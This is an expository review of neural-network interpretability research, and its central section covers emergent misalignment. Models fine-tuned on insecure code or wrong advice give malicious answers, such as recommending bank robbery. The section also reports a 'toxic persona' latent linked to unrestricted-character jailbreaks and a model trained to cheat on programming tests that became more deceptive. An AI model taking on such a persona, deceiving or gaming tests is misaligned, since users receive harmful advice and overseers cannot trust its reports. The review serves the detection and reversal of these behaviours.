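| Attention to the previous token | Much as before |
| The whole first-layer computation | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Everything needed to find the matching image | A smooth fall in the loss |
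| Everything needed to copy the label | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first-layer computation and the copying | A smoother fall, with no clear plateau |

The team concluded that three computations have to develop together: passing information about the previous token forward, matching the new image to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two. The third helps explain how the training data affect when induction heads form. Using more classes of image slowed the matching but not the copying, and using more labels did the reverse. Induction heads formed later in both cases.

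Clamping during training gives better evidence about learning than ablating a series of checkpoints, which can show only when the behaviour starts to depend on a part. It is also more specific than the 2022 experiment that altered the architecture, because that change made the whole mechanism easier to form. But each clamp requires a new training run, and the experimenter must already know which computation to supply. Singh and colleagues studied small networks without MLPs on an artificial task, so the three computations may not fully explain the timing in large language models.

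Experimenters can also intervene partway through training, as Jhunjhunwala and colleagues did when they froze some of their robot's weights. A similar approach could test a TCA component that grows during training, by returning to the checkpoint just before the growth, holding the component's units at their existing averages and continuing training. If the network still learns the behaviour, other units can produce it, even if ablating the original units in the finished network destroys the behaviour. Since ordinary reruns also differ, the comparison needs several runs with and without the intervention.

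## A worked case of broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this **emergent misalignment**. Training on wrong medical, legal or financial advice can cause it too. When a user needed money quickly, a copy of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

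Researchers have since compared models before and after this kind of fine-tuning to find the latents and attention heads that changed most, then intervened on them.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. They also made datasets of secure and insecure code. Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect datasets, but not the correct ones, caused broad misalignment.

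To measure misalignment, the team asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded how malicious each answer was from 1 to 5, and the team counted a 4 or 5 as misaligned. They resampled incoherent answers and read some of the high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned.

They then searched for the latents behind the behaviour:

1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, before any chat training. It had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active on each token.
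2. They ran the original chat model and each fine-tuned model on the 44 questions and computed the change in each latent's average activation, $\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\text{ft}}-\bar z_i^{\text{orig}}$.
3. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models, ranked the latents and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
4. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
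5. For each of the 40, they found the greatest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment at that strength.
6. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction along these ten latents.

Steering the original model with the final ten latents caused misalignment, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced it. The team named each latent by its rank in step 3, which ordered latents by how much their activation rose. The strongest of the ten was number 10, and the others ranged from 31 to 573. The change in activation narrowed 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but it was a poor guide to which of those affected misalignment.

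In pretraining text, latent 10, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotes from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and especially on those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. When a jailbreak of this type was randomly paired with a harmless prompt, the latent's peak activation was higher on the jailbreak 96% of the time. When it was paired with another type of jailbreak, the peak was higher on the unrestricted-character jailbreak 93% of the time. Several of the other latents activate on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

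These **persona latents** have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a satire latent caused factual errors. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of a single latent.

### Detecting and reversing the change

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its average activation on a single question was usually enough to tell them apart. But the team had chosen the latent using nine of these misaligned models, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect misalignment in other models.

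The latent also served as an early warning, because its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 questions, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

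One experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. Steering the original model with it lowered the prediction loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised the loss on almost every dataset of correct advice. Wrong advice is more likely from a toxic character, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the incorrect data but also strengthens the character's other behaviours.

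A little more training reversed the effect. After 35 steps on secure code, the misalignment score was 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. At four examples per step, that is about 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. But after the health training, the toxic persona latent was still above its original level, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

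Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had questions that revealed it. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the four strongest were still among the top 100, but two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. They read the descriptions of the latents whose activation rose or fell most and chose 126 that seemed relevant.

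Steering with 25 of the 126 latents caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a latent for jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the three models with reported averages, steering with random latents that had changed by similarly large amounts produced misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. Misalignment is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of steering.

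As in GPT-4o, the size of a latent's change didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause. Nor did the amount of misalignment a latent could cause predict how much it could suppress. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, steering away from the strongest latent failed to restore good behaviour across the fields tested.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier replication in which all ten relevant latents in Llama-3.1-8B recurred in three separate fine-tuning runs. That set included three of the four Llama latents that Vetter and colleagues found, though both studies used the same dictionary. Delta-Crosscoder, which trains its own dictionary, also found latents that caused broad misbehaviour in models trained on bad advice.

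It is less clear whether text written by people can cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues retrieved the web documents that most activated the persona latents and fine-tuned models on them. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and many answers were incoherent. When they instead fine-tuned models on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents, up to 10.8% of the models' answers were misaligned and few were incoherent. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on the lowest-rated answers people wrote to chemistry questions.

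The best-rated answers also caused some misalignment, so part of this effect may be a general loss of good behaviour. OpenAI similarly found that its models trained on human text gave some malicious answers, but they also became incoherent, and the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. Looking inside the model helps here because two models with similar misalignment scores may be misbehaving for different reasons.

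### Three attention heads in three fine-tuned models

A dictionary latent is a direction in one layer, so finding one doesn't show which parts of the network write to it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those parts in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them.

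For each of the three fine-tuned models, they averaged the activations over 50 misaligned answers and over 50 good answers to the same questions, and took the difference as the misalignment direction. They then ran the original model on the questions and replaced one attention head's output at a time with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. A head's score was how far its replacement turned the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads in earlier layers, three were in the top five for all three models.

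Chance is a poor explanation for this overlap. The top heads all came from six layers with 96 heads in total, and three random sets of five from those 96 would have about 0.014 heads in common on average. However, the method may explain some of the overlap. All three directions came from the same 100 answers, all written by the medical model, so they may have shared features of that model's style, which would favour the same heads.

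The main test doesn't have this problem, because it uses each model's own answers. The researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model, and sampled 16 answers to each of nine questions. A language model from DeepSeek judged the answers. For comparison, the researchers made the same kind of replacement for ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five. The final row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

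| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, misaligned answers | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of misalignment remaining | 59% | 25% | 27% |

The top heads clearly matter in the finance and sports models. The result is weaker in the medical model, because replacing random heads also lowered misalignment. Replacing the top heads lowered it by 10.6 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. The answers did not become less coherent in any of the three models.

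The three shared heads also have partly the same function in each model. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the second model preferred a fixed set of misaligned answers to good ones. The copied outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the second model's own outputs. Different datasets therefore seem to change behaviour partly through the same heads. But all three models started from the same weights, and each dataset had only one training run, so the result may not hold for other models or runs.

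### The misalignment that remains

Replacing the top five heads left between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment. The other heads may account for some of the remainder, and so may the MLPs, which fine-tuning also changed but the search didn't cover. The five heads also explained only part of the shift in activations. Copying them all into the original model moved its activations 22% of the way to the medical model's along the misalignment direction, compared with 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The medical model, where the heads explained the least, also kept the most misalignment when they were replaced.

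The five heads' outputs depend on earlier layers, which fine-tuning also altered, so the heads may mostly pass on changes that began there. The researchers also didn't test whether copying the heads into the original model makes it give misaligned answers, so there is no evidence that these heads are sufficient to cause the misbehaviour.

Steering can make the behaviour look more concentrated than it is, because it can push a latent far below its normal range. In Gemma 2 9B, Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment to about 1% by steering away from a single latent. In the medical version of that model, steering towards a latent for polite uncertainty worked about as well.

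Ablation left much more of the behaviour intact. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), removing the misalignment direction from a Qwen2.5 model reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. This reduction is probably a better estimate of how much the behaviour depended on that one direction.

### When the misalignment appears

The toxic persona latent came from a dictionary trained before fine-tuning, so the model must already have represented something like it. Fine-tuning made the latent more active. It may also have created new features, but a fixed dictionary can't gain latents for them.

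Schreiber and Goldstein (2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*) fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, saving checkpoints to find out when the behaviour itself appears. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code with both random seeds. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In one run, this checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, so misalignment came late relative to the task but early in training. It may have begun earlier, when it was too small to be statistically significant.

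Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in models trained mostly on bad advice. Misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule didn't make a model behave much better at the same loss. The two findings are compatible if the loss keeps falling after the model has mostly learned the task. Stopping early would then work because the model fits the bad data less closely.

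In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a sudden transition. Earlier studies had reported that the LoRA weights change direction sharply when misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. They saw one such change, around step 200, and none in the later phases, and it didn't consistently match the model's behaviour.

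They also found that answer length had skewed their own evidence for rapid recovery. Training on 40 examples of good advice had seemed to realign the model, which stayed aligned when training on bad advice resumed, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. OpenAI's result after 35 steps needs to be checked for the same length difference.

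The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned and the activations moved towards the misalignment direction. When training updated all the weights, only 0.3% were misaligned and the activations moved slightly away from it. Bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even when all the weights could change. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in open models, which may be why so few models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study were affected, while all four of Vetter and colleagues' models were.

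Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model's activations away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50% across three random seeds, while steering in random directions caused no increase. Suppressing a direction during training can therefore have the opposite effect to removing it from a finished model. One possible explanation is that training changed the weights to push activations further towards misalignment, compensating for the steering, and this change remained once the steering stopped.

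## Decomposing contributions or weights, and training sparse networks

Most of the methods so far decompose activations and then use interventions to check what the parts do. The low-tensor-rank models, which factorise weights over learning, are an exception. Some researchers argue that the activations of a dense network, in which most units connect to most others, are the wrong thing to decompose. In the three-unit example, the final activations on task A are (2, 3, 1), but we can't tell from these values that the output depends only on unit 1.

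The alternatives are to decompose each unit's effect on the output, to decompose the weights, or to train a network whose parts separate more easily.

### Decomposing contributions

A unit's **contribution** is the part of the output that it accounts for on a given input. The simplest estimate multiplies the unit's activation by the slope of the output $y$ with respect to it:

$$C_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

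In the three-unit example, the contributions are (2, 0, 0), so the two irrelevant units drop out before any decomposition begins.

The slope at a single point can give a wrong estimate of a unit's contribution. Suppose the output equals $h$ but can't exceed 1, and $h$ is 2. A small change in $h$ has no effect, so the estimated contribution is 0, even though removing the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, described earlier, avoid this by using the slopes along the whole path from a baseline input to the actual one. Here the output rises with $h$ until both reach 1 and then stays level, so the contribution is 1.

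Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on contributions instead of activations. They call the method CODEC. For the image classifier ResNet-50, it works as follows:

1. For each of 50,000 images, compute every neuron's contribution to the score of the class that the network favours.
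2. Add up the contributions over image positions, which gives one number per channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions).
3. Train an SAE on the positive contributions, with three times as many latents as channels. The team calls these latents modes.

Using only the favoured class keeps the data in a flat table of images and channels. Recording separate contributions to all 1,000 classes would add a third dimension, giving 50 billion numbers for a layer of 1,000 channels.

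Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer tested. They also revealed opposing effects that activations can't show. A ReLU channel's activation is never negative, but a strongly active channel may still lower the favoured class's score. In early layers, channels that raised the score strongly at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. This link weakened in deeper layers.

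In ResNet-50's middle layers, contribution modes matched image classes better than activation modes did, although the SAE received no class labels. This comparison favours contributions, which already reflect the network's answer because they are measured towards the predicted class. Ablation is a fairer test, and removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, fewer channels had to be removed when they were chosen by contribution modes than by activation modes.

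In ViT-B, an image transformer, the most informative channels were a poor guide to the ones that drove the answer. Activation modes correlated with the classes more closely than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the residual stream, removing the leading channels of a class's activation mode harmed other classes more than the class itself. Removing the leading channels of its contribution mode had the intended effect, though a weaker one than in ResNet-50. The team suggests that some channels that signal a class may also suppress it.

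The extra computation is moderate. Integrated gradients for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a simpler gradient method, and each SAE took three to seven minutes to train. For Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, integrated gradients took about eight seconds per 128-token input. Melander and colleagues measured only running time for this model and trained no SAE on the results, so there is no evidence yet that contribution modes are useful in language models.

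Researchers can instead decompose activations and measure the contributions afterwards, as Bayazit and colleagues did for their crosscoder's latents. A single dictionary of activations then serves many behaviours, while CODEC needs new contributions for each output of interest. A contribution can also differ from the effect of an ablation. Suppose the output is $h_1+h_2$, capped at 1, and both units have an activation of 1. Integrated gradients give each unit a contribution of 0.5, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

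The two approaches can also be combined by applying TCA to an array of contributions indexed by unit, task and checkpoint. In the three-unit example, if the output equals unit 1's activation throughout training, TCA then needs only one component, with unit factor (1, 0, 0), task factor (1, 0) and training factor (0, 1, 2). Unit 2, whose activation grew just as much but had no effect on the output, gets a weight of zero.

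### Decomposing weights

Contributions and activations are both results of a computation that the weights carry out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decompose the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components that each assign a value to every weight in the network. It trains them to have three properties:

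- Faithfulness means that the components add up to the network's weights. The loss is the squared difference between the two.
- Minimality means that few components are needed on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the top few, and trains these to reproduce the original output.
- Simplicity means that each component involves little machinery. A penalty on the singular values of its matrices pushes their ranks down.

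The three features in two dimensions show what this can achieve. The matrix that turns the features' strengths into a hidden state is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only feature 1 is active, the last two matrices produce zero, so removing them does not change the hidden state. There are three rank-1 components, although the hidden state has only two dimensions. APD found components of this kind in a toy model of superposition. It also recovered, with a small error in both cases, the known parts of a network that computed more functions than it had neurons and of one that spread each function over several layers.

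Every APD component is as large as the network, so a hundred components for a model with 67 million parameters would contain 6.7 billion numbers. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one **subcomponents** $uv^\top$, where $v$ is the direction a subcomponent reads from the incoming activations and $u$ is the direction it writes to the output. For a 3,072-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent needs 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million.

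SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, trained to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, between 0 and 1, on each input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1 and checks that the output barely changes. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always left unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be reduced by any amount.

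Removing the unimportant subcomponents in many combinations is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. If one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3. The stricter test also rules out a decomposition with a separate component for each training input, which would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

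### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

SPD had mostly been limited to toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, extends it to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also uses gradient ascent to find the permitted reductions that damage the output most, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

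The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, but only 9,972 came into use, and on average 205 mattered at each token. In the table, a lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows how much of its original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
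| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

With only its important subcomponents, the model therefore predicts text about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training. The decomposition is also robust only to a weak adversary. After the adversary searched for harmful reductions for 20 steps, the predictions had a KL divergence from the original ones of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 320 steps, it was 40. Complete robustness may not be desirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference between weights that the model doesn't use.

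VPD has two advantages over the dictionaries described earlier. First, its subcomponents don't seem to split into narrower ones. With up to four times as many subcomponents available, VPD used roughly the same number, while transcoders, dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, kept adding narrower latents. Second, VPD can find attention mechanisms that span several heads. Most subcomponents of the matrices that control where the model attends had weights in every head of their layer. A study that swaps whole heads, like Haseeb and Tahir's, may therefore swap only part of such a mechanism.

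Experiments with VPD also showed that a common way of finding circuits, which is to look for a few components that produce a behaviour when everything else is removed, can miss most of the computation. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, but when an adversary could bring back other subcomponents in any proportion, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 against the same adversary. The six are enough to produce the word, but the model also needs many others to suppress competing predictions.

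The results were less impressive when Bushnaq and colleagues tested editing. They changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA training on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Training on only ten examples caused fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They had also picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

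Defenders of activation methods can reasonably point to the comparison with transcoders. With each method's usual training objective, VPD reconstructed the model better at a given sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when both used the same objective. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. VPD also needs a second transformer to predict the importances, as well as a search for harmful reductions during training. Nobody has shown that it works on models with billions of parameters, where researchers already use SAEs.

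So far, VPD describes only a finished model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update as a change to existing subcomponents plus anything new, or decomposing only the weight changes from fine-tuning. Either approach would directly address how training builds a behaviour, but they haven't tried either.

### Training networks whose parts separate

Another option is to change the network instead of the analysis. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each connection in proportion to its length and strength. The method also swaps neurons to shorten their connections. In small networks, neurons that work together end up near each other, so modules become visible in a plot of the network.

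Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) later found, in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, that modules can form without any notion of distance. They trained one network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units on five arithmetic tasks, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. Given two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, the network had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$, with separate output units for each.

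To find each task's module, the researchers set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much each task's output changed. In each weight matrix, they kept the quarter of weights with the largest effect on the task, except any whose effect was almost zero, and removed the rest together. The remaining network kept most of its accuracy on the chosen task and lost more on the others. Accuracy was measured per binary digit, so random guessing would score about 50%. The researchers found similar modules in networks trained on logic or pairs of digit images, and in a small transformer.

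Their measure of specialisation is close to fractional task variance, but it scores weights by their effects instead of units by their activity. If $p_r$ is task $r$'s share of a weight's total effect, the weight's score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-1/5}{1-1/5}.$$

A weight that affects only one task scores 1, one that affects two tasks equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. The researchers averaged these scores, counting weights with larger effects more heavily.

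Specialisation developed during training, mainly in the deepest of the three hidden layers. With a fairly strong penalty, that layer's median score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 epochs to 0.88 after 5,000. Without a penalty, the score was 0.28 at the end of training. The first layer stayed mostly shared. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without favouring zeros, produced larger modules that preserved their tasks less well.

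The selection rule, which keeps only a quarter of the weights, may explain part of the difference in how well modules preserve their tasks. If a task depends on more than a quarter of the weights, as it may in a dense network, the rule will reduce performance on it even if the task has its own module. The accuracies are also relative to each network's own accuracy, so they don't show how much the penalty reduced performance.

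The researchers could reuse the modules without further training. They fed the addition module's answer and $a$ into the multiplication module to compute $a(a+b)$. They also computed $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and added the results. With the stronger penalties, both methods were at least as accurate as the full network. Recombination also worked without a penalty, so sparsity isn't necessary for reuse, but the modules were much larger.

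OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They removed parts until only those needed for a simple task remained. One of the resulting circuits closes a quotation in computer code with the right mark. One neuron in it detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation.

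These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models with similar prediction loss. But at equal size, models with fewer nonzero weights predicted text worse. Larger models eased this trade-off, though the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Whether the findings carry over to dense networks

A sparse network may solve a task differently from a dense one, so a circuit found in the sparse network is only a hypothesis about the dense one. The arithmetic study gives some reason to doubt that the dense network has the same circuit, because the networks trained without a penalty had much less specialised weights, even though the tasks and architecture were the same.

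The dense networks may still have had modules despite their low scores, because Shi, Ouyang and Qian tested single weights, and a rotation of the hidden units can spread a module over many weights. Saha and colleagues found separable subspaces in tanh networks whose individual units looked mixed. Searching for such subspaces in the arithmetic networks trained without the penalty would show whether the penalty created the modules or only aligned them with the units.

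Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps, which they call bridges, between its activations and those of an existing dense model. A researcher can then edit an interpretable unit in the sparse model and use the bridges to translate the edit into the dense one. The first results were encouraging but preliminary. Like a learned patching direction, a translated edit can work through a dormant pathway, so a change in the dense model's behaviour would not by itself show that the two models use the same circuit.
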